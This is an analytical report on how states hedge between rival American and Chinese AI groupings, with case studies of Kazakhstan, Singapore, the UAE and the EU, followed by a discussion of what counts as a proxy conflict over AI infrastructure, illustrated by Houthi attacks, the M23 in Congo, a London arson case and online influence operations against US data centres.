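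## Hedging between two AI suppliers

Washington has not promised its partners any notice before it cuts them off, so a government that worries about this has to protect itself, for example by keeping a second supplier. Political scientists call this hedging, a term from finance, where an investor hedges by buying something that should gain value if the main investment loses value.

### What counts as hedging

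Kuik (2008), in *The Essence of Hedging*, studied how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. He defines hedging as pursuing several policies meant to have "mutually counteracting effects" when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain. Some policies, such as more trade with China, aim at gains, while others, such as military ties with the United States, limit the damage if relations go wrong. In AI, a hedging state keeps useful ties with both rival suppliers to limit its loss if either turns hostile or unreliable.

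A state can be neutral without hedging. Neutrality is a promise to stay out of other states' wars, and a neutral state can still buy everything from one side. Switzerland was neutral throughout the Cold War, but in 1951 it agreed with the United States to restrict its sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

Hedging is also different from indecision, though the two can look alike from outside. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) treats hedging as insurance. A state that commits early may be locked into the losing side's technology, so it can be rational to wait and learn more. But insurance requires giving something up, which an undecided government usually hasn't done. The best evidence of hedging is therefore that a state has spent money or accepted inconvenience to keep a second supplier it did not strictly need.

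A state that builds its own AI system is trying to avoid depending on either rival supplier. Few states can do this for the whole AI stack, and most "national" models replace only one layer of it.

### Kazakhstan joins both groups

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Kazakhstan also signed the looser statement on AI opportunity, according to the press release *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). On 16 July, it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. At a conference there the next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping, spoke second, and opened his speech in Mandarin.

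*Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, gives the fullest account of Kazakhstan's reasons. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports, and its governments have been trying to diversify for decades. They now want AI to make the state and the economy run better and to become an export industry. Kazakhstan can't make the technology for either purpose, so it needs foreign suppliers, and it wants a say in the rules they work under. Joining Pax Silica may also reassure investors, and Alimzhanov (2026) calls it an investment signal in *Kazakhstan's Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*.

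Kazakhstan, which has long borders with both Russia and China, has also dealt with rival powers at the same time for many years, an approach its diplomats call a multi-vector foreign policy. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) points out that joining both groups fits this pattern.

Kazakhstan depends more on the United States than on its other supplier. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. In June 2026 Kazakhstan signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia, for a site called Data Center Valley in the coal town of Ekibastuz. Madiyev says the site will hold 100,000 Nvidia chips and cost $10 billion. Even the two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, started from weights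 that Meta published.

China's publicly known contribution is smaller. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) reports that the Chinese company 01.AI helped build another national model, AlemLLM. Kazakhstan's teachers use OpenAI's products under a national licence. Kazakhstan would lose a partner for one of its models if China withdrew, but a US withdrawal would deprive it of the chips for Data Center Valley, and China could not replace those chips before 2030.

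Kazakhstan has minerals to bargain with. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of what American civilian reactor operators received that year, second only to Canada. A mining company also plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips. Washington could eventually find other sources of uranium, but it would have to consider the risk to its current supply before punishing Kazakhstan for joining WAICO.

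By November 2026 Kazakhstan was still in both groups. Alekeyev thinks it offers each power something different, giving Washington a platform to promote the voluntary safety rules that six American companies signed at the White House in September, and Beijing a founding member for its organisation. Both offers are easy to make because neither requires Kazakhstan to refuse anyone's technology.

Data Center Valley is under construction, but published figures for its 2027 capacity differ. RUSI reported in October that the minister planned to open 186 megawatts that year, while Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water*, gives 304 megawatts in three data centres. The eventual target is one gigawatt. A shortage of electricity may delay the project as much as a shortage of chips does. Kazakhstan used 124.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and generated 123.1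 billion, a shortfall of 1.5 billion. At full load, 304 megawatts of data centres would use another 2.7 billion a year. The national grid operator still expects a surplus by 2029, but this depends on building 13 gigawatts of new power stations by then.

### The draft American letter

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement to choose between the two groups. An American official told Reuters that the letter was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The Jerusalem Post carried the full story.

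In the draft, officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They called signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment that a state could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China, but countries that joined the Chinese framework would lose their place in the American one.

The wording would leave Kazakhstan room to argue that WAICO's expectations don't conflict with those of Pax Silica, because WAICO does not require its members to refuse American chips or share American secrets. The Times of Central Asia similarly argues that what matters is what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether that affects any Pax Silica project. On the published evidence, Kazakhstan has agreed to very little so far.

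Washington does not appear to have sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when officials meant to send it, and the State Department refused to comment. On 9 November Alekeyev wrote that it had not been sent and could still change. He is a commentator rather than an official, but Kazakhstan's continued membership of both groups fits his account.

The threat may have had some effect even as a draft, because governments can now read in Reuters that joining WAICO could lose them their place in Pax Silica. No Pax Silica member is known to have joined WAICO since the report, though few had shown any sign of wanting to before it. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* quotes the China analyst Rui Ma, who thinks the letter could hurt Washington more than it helps, because other countries would see one side restricting access while the other promotes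 open technology. Reuters also reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, which would weaken that contrast.

### When hedging pays

A simple calculation shows how much a threat like this should worry a hedging state. Suppose that access to American AI is worth 10 to a state, and access to Chinese AI is worth 6. Access to both is worth 13 rather than 16, because the two can do many of the same jobs. If the state uses both, there is a probability *q* that the United States cuts it off, leaving it with only the Chinese AI. The expected value of hedging is then

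13(1 − *q*) + 6*q* = 13 − 7*q*

A state that uses only American AI gets 10. Hedging is therefore better as long as *q* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how unequal the two offers are. For Kazakhstan, American AI might be worth 12, Chinese AI 2, and both together 13. Hedging would then be worth 13 − 11*q*, where *q* is the chance of a cut-off, so it would beat American AI alone only if *q* were below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a state that gets most of its chips from one side should hedge more cautiously than one with two good suppliers.

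Kazakhstan has hedged anyway, and the model leaves out a good reason for doing so. In the model, the cut-off comes without warning, but a state that first receives a letter telling it to choose can leave the Chinese group and keep its American AI. In the first example, it would fall from 13 to 10 rather than to 6, and would end up no worse off than if it had never hedged. The best policy for a state that expects a warning is therefore to join both groups and choose between them only when the warning comes.

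The model also assumes that loyal customers won't be cut off, but the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models applied to both allies and rivals. If the supplier cuts off one customer in ten at random, and a loyal state has no substitute ready, American AI alone is worth only 9. A hedging state that is cut off still has its Chinese AI.

| What the United States does | Value of using both | Value of American AI alone | Using both is better if |
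|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off hedging states without warning | 13 − 7*q* | 10 | *q* is below 43% |
| Warns hedging states, which then drop Chinese AI | 13 − 3*q* | 10 | *q* is below 100% |
| Cuts off hedging states without warning, and one customer in ten at random | 12.3 − 6.3*q* | 9 | *q* is below 52% |

Expulsion from Pax Silica is also much less serious than losing access to American AI. A state that Washington expelled might keep buying Nvidia chips, so *q* should measure only the risk of losing access to the chips and models. But the calculation uses averages, and a cautious government may care more about the worst case. At *q* = 30 per cent, hedging is worth 10.9 on average, but there is a three-in-ten chance of ending up with 6. A government that could not run its hospitals on 6 might prefer a guaranteed 10.

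Finally, *q* isn't fixed. Washington can more easily punish one hedging state than twenty, and it is less likely to punish a state whose uranium it needs. Hedging can also improve the American offer if Washington thinks it has to compete, though it could worsen the offer if Washington keeps its best models for states it trusts.

### Singapore

Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in January that this followed Singapore's practice of working with international partners for mutual benefit. China then invited Singapore to join WAICO. According to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026), the government said in September that it would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other partners, and noted that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations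 (ASEAN) had no position on either group.

Singapore has also used Chinese technology where it was useful, so the unanswered invitation may reflect more than indecision. In 2025 its national AI programme released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier versions built on models from Meta and Google. This is a hedge between model suppliers, and it cost little because Qwen has open weights.

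The June cut-off made relying on American AI look less safe. In July an opposition member of parliament asked how Singapore's government would secure access to frontier models if the United States imposed further restrictions, and how far behind the frontier the country could accept being (Workers' Party, *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions*, 2026).

In mid-November, Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. Within days, the United States put it on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk of chips reaching China. The list also includes Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, and sending advanced AI chips to any of the five now requires an American licence, according to *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026). American investigators are examining whether Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, illegally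 diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

Kazakhstan, the one state that had joined both groups, already needed licences for such chips, so the rule put a founding member of Pax Silica in much the same position. Washington seems to care most about where chips end up and who uses them, and membership of the right organisation does not settle either question. A state could stay out of WAICO and still lose access to chips because of one company's customers.

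Singapore responded by trying to look more trustworthy. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026), the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the country would not condone firms that used Singapore to break foreign laws. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised this cooperation and promised that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access, but he did not say that Singapore would come off the list. Chen (2026) argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone to protect its interests in advanced chips, even at its partners' expense.

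Singapore has also looked for rules that would bind both rivals. In September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Framework conventions usually set general aims and leave specific duties to later agreements. If both powers joined one, Singapore could cooperate with each of them on safety without appearing to take a side.

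### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has hedged by working with the United States in some areas and China in others. It hosts American troops and has signed the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations. But it joined BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia, in 2024, and its main telephone companies use Huawei equipment in their 5G networks. The United States objected to this equipment when the UAE wanted to buy F-35 fighter aircraft, and the UAE suspended those talks in 2021.

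For AI, the United Arab Emirates chose American suppliers over Chinese ones. In late 2023 the head of G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The UAE therefore gave up Chinese suppliers where Washington insisted and kept them where it could. This hedge carries less political risk than Kazakhstan's because it does not involve joining a rival AI group, which American officials could object to. It also offers less protection. Huawei's radio equipment would keep the UAE's telephones working after an American cut-off, but it could not run a large AI model. For AI itself, the UAE has mostly accepted dependence on the United States in return for a large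 supply of chips.

### The European Union

In June 2026 the European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU and proposed a technology package meant to make Europe less reliant on foreign suppliers. The Next Web describes the EU's policy this year as a third position, combining rules that favour EU-made products with support for European compute, satellites and AI models. The local-content threshold for hardware starts at 5 per cent, so foreign firms could still supply most of a server.

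This is closer to building one's own system than to hedging in Kuik's sense. The EU buys American AI now and hopes to have more of its own later, rather than keeping Chinese AI in reserve in case American AI fails. The Commission can sign Pax Silica without contradicting this approach, because the declaration also includes a call for signatories to reduce excessive dependencies, and European officials may count reliance on American cloud companies among them.

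Europe's own AI system is still far from complete. Mistral, the leading French developer, trains general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places it below the frontier in training compute. But the EU is stronger than either rival in chip-making machines because of ASML. An American threat to withdraw AI from Europe would be riskier for Washington than the same threat to Singapore, since Europe could retaliate through ASML, though it would first have to persuade the Dutch government.

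### States that mediate between the rivals

Tran argues that waiting can be rational as a form of insurance, and that some states can also turn their position between the rivals into influence. Nobody, including the developers, fully understands how large AI models produce their answers, so rival governments can't easily check each other's systems by inspecting them. They have to rely on procedures such as audits and certificates, which in Tran's view gives influence to third countries that both sides trust to run them. Tran calls these countries technological swing states.

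The paper compares three cases and traces how each government acted. It uses terms from network theory but does not measure a network or estimate how much influence any state gained.

- South Korea delays. It is forecast to make about 19 per cent of the world's semiconductors in 2025, including more than 60 per cent of memory, but more than half of its chip exports in 2024 went to China. After the American controls of 2022, it obtained exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their Chinese factories.
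- Singapore aligns selectively. It works with different powers on different subjects and offers its testing and certification rules to all of them.
- India tries to change what the debate is about. As chair of the G20 in 2023, it promoted AI for development and inclusion, where other governments had stressed security and caution.

The Korean case is the most concrete, and it shows how fragile these gains are. Washington revoked the exemptions in August 2025 and later replaced them with one-year approvals. Delay bought the two companies time, but the United States decided how much. South Korea's top-tier status under an American chip rule of January 2025 came before the threat to the exemptions, although Tran presents it as part of the country's response to this pressure. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, before it revoked the exemptions.

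The claim about mediation is less well supported. Tran gives no example of the United States and China both accepting a Singaporean or Indian certificate in place of their own checks. Such a case would be strong evidence for the theory. The paper shows that these states have kept working with both sides and helped write international principles, but not that they have mediated between the rivals. Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a first exploration and does not claim a full causal theory.

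### Whether research is splitting into two spheres

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) studies scientists rather than governments. It uses 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, plus about 1.24 million other papers that cite them. For each year, it counts how many papers researchers from each pair of countries wrote together and how often papers from the two countries cited each other.

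Raw counts would mislead, because countries that publish a lot also collaborate a lot. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia wrote only 52, but those 52 were 15 per cent of Tunisia's collaborations, against 5 per cent of Italy's. The researchers therefore generated 500 random networks for each year, which kept each country's total collaborations and number of partners the same on average. They then calculated

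*z* = (*w* − E[*w*]) / σ[*w*]

where *w* is the actual number of joint papers, E[*w*] is the average number in the random networks, and σ[*w*] is their standard deviation. A *z* above 2 means that two countries work together much more than chance would predict. They did the same for citations, then grouped pairs of countries by how both scores changed between 2000 and 2021.

By this measure, the United States and China have moved steadily apart. Since 2008, their researchers have written more AI papers together than those of any other pair of countries, but the number has grown more slowly than the two countries' output would predict. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17.

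Only some other countries moved towards one power and away from the other. Among the 30 that publish the most, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. A larger group, including Brazil and Spain, moved towards China with no clear trend towards or away from the United States. The main findings held under two other methods of generating the random networks, though some countries changed groups. Australia, for example, moved towards China alone in the main analysis and towards both powers in one of the alternatives.

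These spheres have little to do with political alliances. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their security, and Taiwan makes the chips that Washington keeps from China, yet their scientists shifted their collaborations towards China. A professor in Seoul who writes a paper with a former student in Beijing isn't acting for the South Korean government. The data on collaborations end in 2021, a year before the main American chip controls and well before either AI group existed. The study is good evidence that researchers in many countries had working ties with both sides, which makes hedging easier, but it can't show whether those ties survived the events of 2026.

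### A third group

Some governments would rather not depend on either power, and together they might form a third group. Chatham House argues that the AI market could become multipolar. It points to military spending on AI outside the two leading countries, closer ties between AI companies and governments, a wider push for self-reliance, and the possibility that investors will stop paying for ever larger frontier models. If money moved from frontier research to cheaper models and practical uses, smaller countries would have a better chance. Chatham House admits this is speculative. As of December 2026, American companies hold all top ten places on a leading index, which is evidence against multipolarity at the frontier.

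The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is the most recent attempt at cooperation without the United States or China. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have AI systems tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta also did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

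The Paris Call is weak evidence of a third group. The signatories did not agree to supply each other with chips or models, so having signed would not help a member that lost access to American AI. Several of the companies are the American suppliers that a third group would want to depend on less. The Paris Call shows that some governments will sign a text on AI safety without waiting for the United States or China, and shared alerts could be useful to them even if they never become a bloc.

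Domestic law shows a similar pattern. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. These states agree about what to regulate, which would help them draft a common text, but most have not yet imposed binding requirements on developers.

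A third group would have the most power if it organised around chips instead of safety rules. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines, processors and memory that neither the United States nor China can replace quickly. Together they could demand guaranteed access to American models in return for these supplies. But all four depend on the United States for protection, the Netherlands through NATO and the others against China or North Korea. They would be threatening their own protector, which helps explain why Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration instead.

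## What counts as a proxy conflict over AI infrastructure

A state that buys from both the United States and China has technology from each on its territory, and either country could damage the other's technology there. Either could pay or arm a local group to do this instead of sending its own forces. Commentators call this a proxy war, but many also use the term whenever two great powers favour different sides, even in an auction for a telecoms licence.

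### Definition and tests

Mumford (2013), in *Proxy Warfare*, defines proxy war as outsiders' "indirect engagement in a conflict" whose outcome they want to influence. Openly sending troops does not count, because that is direct intervention. An older definition is about danger. In a war by proxy, Bar-Siman-Tov wrote in 1984, the proxy "undertakes the heavier risk", a line that Rauta (2021) quotes in *Framers, founders, and reformers*. Together the two definitions suggest four tests for a proxy conflict:

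- A state backs a third party, for example with money, weapons, training or shelter.
- The third party has aims of its own and does the acting.
- The sponsor's own forces stay out.
- The harm falls on the sponsor's rival.

A group with its own aims might fight even without a sponsor, but a hired arsonist would not. Harm means damage to something the rival already has or is building, so a lost sale does not count. A proxy's actions need not be violent. The Strategy Bridge's *The New Era of the Proliferated Proxy War* (2017) extends the idea of proxy war to third parties that carry out cyberattacks and information operations.

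Jenne and Siroky (2023), in *The Return of Great Power Proxy Wars?*, prefer the narrower Cold War definition, in which rival powers back opposite sides in a third country. In armed conflicts over control of a government between 1975 and 2015, they found great powers on opposite sides in only 11 per cent of the conflict-years. In 62 per cent, great powers only defended the government. But a proxy with a single sponsor can wreck a data centre, so the broader definition is more useful for AI.

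One-sided backing is common. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) counts 285 rebel groups active since 1945, of which 134 had a clear or widely accepted foreign patron and another 30 allegedly had one.

### Why sponsors lose control of proxies

Salehyan explains that a government using a proxy pays for weapons but loses no soldiers, and other governments usually condemn it less than if it had invaded. Local fighters also know the terrain and the people. But the sponsor gives up some control over the war.

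Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The sponsor (the principal) hires a proxy (the agent) that knows more about its own abilities and conduct than the sponsor does. The sponsor may therefore choose a bad proxy, which is called adverse selection. Even a capable proxy may keep the money, attack the wrong people or turn on its sponsor, which is called agency slack.

A proxy can turn against its sponsor, as Laurent Kabila did against Rwanda. In the 1990s, Rwanda armed his rebels to overthrow the government of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo. After Kabila won, he expelled his Rwandan advisers and, like his predecessor, armed Rwanda's enemies. Che Guevara, who had worked with Kabila in the 1960s, had advised Cuba against supporting him, partly because of his drinking and womanizing.

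A sponsor can screen candidates, watch the one it chooses and punish disobedience. Threatening to withdraw support works only if the proxy still needs that support, and Salehyan thinks this is why some sponsors give their proxies enough to survive but not enough to win. A proxy with several sponsors is harder to discipline. The Angolan rebel group UNITA had help from the United States, South Africa and other African states, so it could risk displeasing any one of them.

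The economist Eli Berman is more optimistic, though he too says that "proxies cheat" (Berman 2021) in *Book Talk*, an interview about *Proxy Wars*, the 2019 book he edited with the political scientist David Lake. In six of the book's nine case studies, sponsors noticed the cheating, tightened their incentives and monitoring, and got the proxy to comply. In most of these cases, a powerful state was helping a local ally suppress violence, and the sponsor could often make its aid conditional in public and keep its own people on the spot. A state secretly paying for attacks on a rival's data centres could not use either method of control without making its role easier to discover and harder to deny.

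### Contracts and the contest over 5G

Rival bids to supply a national data centre are the most common contest over AI infrastructure and the least like proxy conflict. In May 2025, the United States warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could break American export controls. Days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of the chips in a national project, but the deputy minister's office withdrew the announcement the next day. Malaysia was choosing a supplier for itself. The United States may have deprived Huawei of a customer, but it did so through its own rules and did not back anyone to damage Huawei's property.

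The contest over Huawei's 5G equipment lasted longer, so it is a better guide to what works in third countries. From 2018 the United States urged other governments to keep Huawei out of their mobile networks, and China urged them to let it in.

| Means | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American warnings about spying and future intelligence-sharing | Britain, January 2020 | Britain let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its networks |
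| American controls on the chips Huawei could buy | Britain, July 2020 | Britain banned new purchases and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027 |
| American help with refinancing Chinese loans | Ecuador, January 2021 | Ecuador ended up renegotiating with Chinese state banks in 2022 |
| Chinese commercial retaliation | Sweden, 2021 | Ericsson's share of a large Chinese 5G tender fell from about 11 to 2 per cent, but Sweden kept its ban |
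| Low prices and Chinese state loans | Many developing countries | Huawei and ZTE made about half of 5G radio sales outside China and the G7 |

The British case is the clearest, because the government changed its mind within six months. Its security agency concluded that American controls would force Huawei to redesign its equipment around chips that Britain could not vet properly. American warnings about the equipment had failed, but the controls succeeded by making it worse. Chinese threats were less effective, though they may have gained Huawei time in Germany. In December 2019 China's ambassador there warned of "consequences" if Germany excluded Huawei and mentioned German car sales in China. Germany did not agree a phase-out with its telecom operators until 2024.

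Price and finance worked best for China in 5G, but they will be harder to use for AI. Huawei could offer a whole 5G network at a good price and deliver it. It has few AI chips to spare for foreign customers, so a country that takes a cheap Chinese loan to build a data centre may be unable to equip it. The United States can make access to American chips conditional on refusing Huawei's, which it could not do in 5G because no American company made a comparable radio network.

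The 5G contest was commercial competition with some coercion rather than a proxy conflict, because neither side needed proxies and governments made the decisions openly. A rigged tender for an AI data centre would also be commercial competition, even if one bidder bribed the minister. A dispute over a data centre would become a proxy conflict if, for example, China secretly financed a party that took power and then seized an American company's data centre for the party's own reasons.

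### A militia attack on a data centre

Suppose an Iraqi militia that receives Iranian weapons fires drones at an American company's data centre in the Gulf. The militia wants American forces out of Iraq and chooses the target itself, and no Iranian soldier takes part. This case, also hypothetical, would pass all four tests. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres do not count, because Iran carried them out with its own forces.

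The nearest precedent is an attack on oil infrastructure. In January 2022 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen and has received Iranian weapons, attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles, hitting a fuel depot and killing three people. The Houthis had their own motive, because fighters backed by the United Arab Emirates had just driven them out of territory in Yemen. If the target had been an American cloud company's data centre, this would have been a proxy attack on AI infrastructure.

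An earlier attack shows how hard it can be to establish who was responsible. In September 2019, drones and missiles struck Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant and briefly halved the kingdom's oil output. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but UN investigators concluded that they had not launched the attack, and the United States blamed Iran itself. If the United States was right, Abqaiq was a direct Iranian attack claimed by a proxy. If a data centre were attacked, its owner would probably spend months unsure who did it.

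Even a clear case of a proxy attack might not be part of the rivalry between the American and Chinese groups. Iran has signed the WAICO agreement, but it has quarrelled with the United States since 1979 and does not need Chinese encouragement to attack American property. A militia attack would be evidence of a confrontation over AI only if the sponsor chose the target for its role in AI, or if one AI supplier was involved in an attack on the other.

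### Coltan and the M23

Eastern Congo has the best-documented armed conflict around a mineral that electronics makers need. Miners there dig coltan, an ore of tantalum. Manufacturers use tantalum in capacitors, which steady the current in phones and servers, and chipmakers use thin layers of it to keep copper wiring from contaminating the silicon. Rwanda and Congo produced around 60 per cent of the world's tantalum in 2024, according to US Geological Survey figures in *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*. The mines around the Congolese town of Rubaya produce 15 per cent of the world's supply.

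The M23, a rebel movement, controls those mines. allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026), an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, traces more than 2,000 tonnes of smuggled coltan into the electronics supply chain. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026) reports that the M23 and allied Rwandan forces have used drones, anti-aircraft systems and precision missiles, and says the M23 is widely acknowledged to be a Rwandan proxy. Rwanda has denied controlling the group.

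The M23 clearly has a foreign sponsor. UN experts have reported Rwandan support year after year, and found that Rwanda wants to control Congolese territory and resources. The M23 also has its own aims. It taxes trade, runs courts and hopes to govern an autonomous region. Africanews (2026) reports that Joseph Kabila, Laurent's son and a former Congolese president, has met M23 leaders repeatedly since May 2025. It also cites a UN estimate that the group has 30,000 fighters.

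But Rwanda, the M23's sponsor, has also sent its own troops. The UN experts estimated that 14,000 to 18,000 of them were in the two Kivu provinces in late 2025 and saw no sign of a significant withdrawal, Newsday reported in July 2026. That is roughly one for every two M23 fighters. With so many soldiers there, Rwanda's part in the war is hardly indirect, and the M23 no longer bears nearly all the risk. The conflict arguably still fits Mumford's definition, which excludes only the open supply of troops, because Rwanda does not openly admit to a deployment on this scale.

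The war in eastern Congo affects AI's supply chain, as a war in the Gulf affects the price of petrol, but it isn't a proxy conflict over AI. The harm falls on Congo, which is Rwanda's rival but not a rival supplier of AI. Rwanda profits when American or Chinese companies buy its tantalum and isn't trying to deprive them of it.

Outside powers could still turn Congo's war with the M23 into a proxy conflict. Congo pays others to fight, including local militias, the Ugandan army and private military companies. Behalal reports that Erik Prince, the American founder of the military company Blackwater, has a contract with Congo's finance ministry and deployed to the city of Uvira with Congolese special forces in January 2026. Washington and Congo are also expanding their cooperation on minerals. But Prince works for the Congolese government, so on these facts he is a contractor, not an American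 proxy. A two-sided proxy war over minerals would also need China to arm the other side. So far Washington has mostly acted as a mediator, though the M23 still took Uvira for a time, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of the Peace, Security and Cooperation* (2026).

### Saboteurs recruited online

A state can also hire attackers it has never met. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid for Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment. Their organiser, a young Englishman called Dylan Earl, had been in contact with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, on Telegram. A British court sentenced him to 17 years in prison in 2025.

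The case passes most of the tests. Earl's sponsor was Russian, no Russian soldier took part, and the harm fell on Ukraine. It is weakest on whether the attackers had aims of their own, because they mainly wanted money and would have had no reason to burn that warehouse without a client. These mercenaries are closer to tools than to allies, since they don't hold territory and can't continue a campaign after the payments stop.

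Hiring strangers makes it even harder, in some ways, for a sponsor to control its proxies. Earl's handler complained afterwards that Earl had acted too early. A recruit found on Telegram may be incompetent, talk to the police, or be a police officer. But each recruit knows very little, and the sponsor can abandon one without losing anything that took years to build.

An attack of this kind on an AI data centre is hypothetical. It would be harder than burning a warehouse, because data centres have guards, fences and fire suppression. But a saboteur could instead target the substations, transformers and fibre-optic lines that serve the site, which are often much less protected, and a large transformer can take years to replace.

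### Covert influence on data-centre disputes

The best-documented covert operations against American AI infrastructure have used social media. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and generated comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Walker's *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that in August the social network X said it had identified 200,000 accounts in influence operations, of which about 200 were suspected Chinese accounts posting about AI and energy.

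Few people seem to have noticed the campaign. Most posts attracted little or no response, so OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category on a scale that measures how far such campaigns spread. Its finding that the campaign failed is more convincing because it goes against the company's interests. OpenAI needs data centres and would gain if the public blamed China for opposition to them.

Several investors and officials have claimed that foreign interests are behind opposition to data centres. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money", but Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, found little direct evidence for such claims. Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned data centre in Utah, called protest organisers proxies for the Chinese government, then admitted that he had no evidence. He now faces a defamation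 suit, according to Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*.

Richards also examines a widely cited analysis by Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. Alethea found Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts spreading stories against data centres, but most of those stories repeated accurate reporting by American news organisations. The company told Richards that it had not tried to measure the impact.

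Opposition has also grown far too quickly for a few hundred accounts to explain. In polls cited in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026), American voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre nearby. By May 2026, 71 per cent opposed it and 21 per cent supported it. People who live near a proposed site have obvious reasons to worry about noise, water and electricity bills.

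The strongest claim of real sponsorship concerns Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy funder of left-wing activists. A former Treasury adviser alleges that Singham's network delayed $23.6 billion of data-centre investment through protests in 14 states, and federal prosecutors in New York are investigating the network, according to *Former Treasury advisor says probe into 'subversive' anti-AI Singham network is 'enormous'* (Nomani, 2026). Even if the network caused those delays, it would be a Chinese proxy only if Beijing had funded or directed it.

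The documented operations therefore lack a proxy. The contractors behind the fake accounts had no cause of their own, and the residents who did have one had no proven foreign sponsor. If Beijing secretly paid an existing residents' group's legal costs and the group then blocked a data centre, the case would meet all four tests. China has some history of targeting projects like this. In 2022 a pro-Chinese network of fake accounts attacked the Australian company Lynas over a rare-earth plant it planned in Texas.

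| Case | State backs a third party | Own aims, and does the acting | Sponsor's forces stay out | Harm to the sponsor's rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's Huawei project | No | No | Yes | No, only a lost sale |
| Houthi attack on Abu Dhabi, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but to oil |
| M23 in eastern Congo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but the rival is Congo |
| London warehouse fire | Yes | Mostly money | Yes | Yes, but not to AI |
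| Fake accounts against US data centres | Only contractors | No | Yes | None measured |
| Militia attack on a US data centre (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

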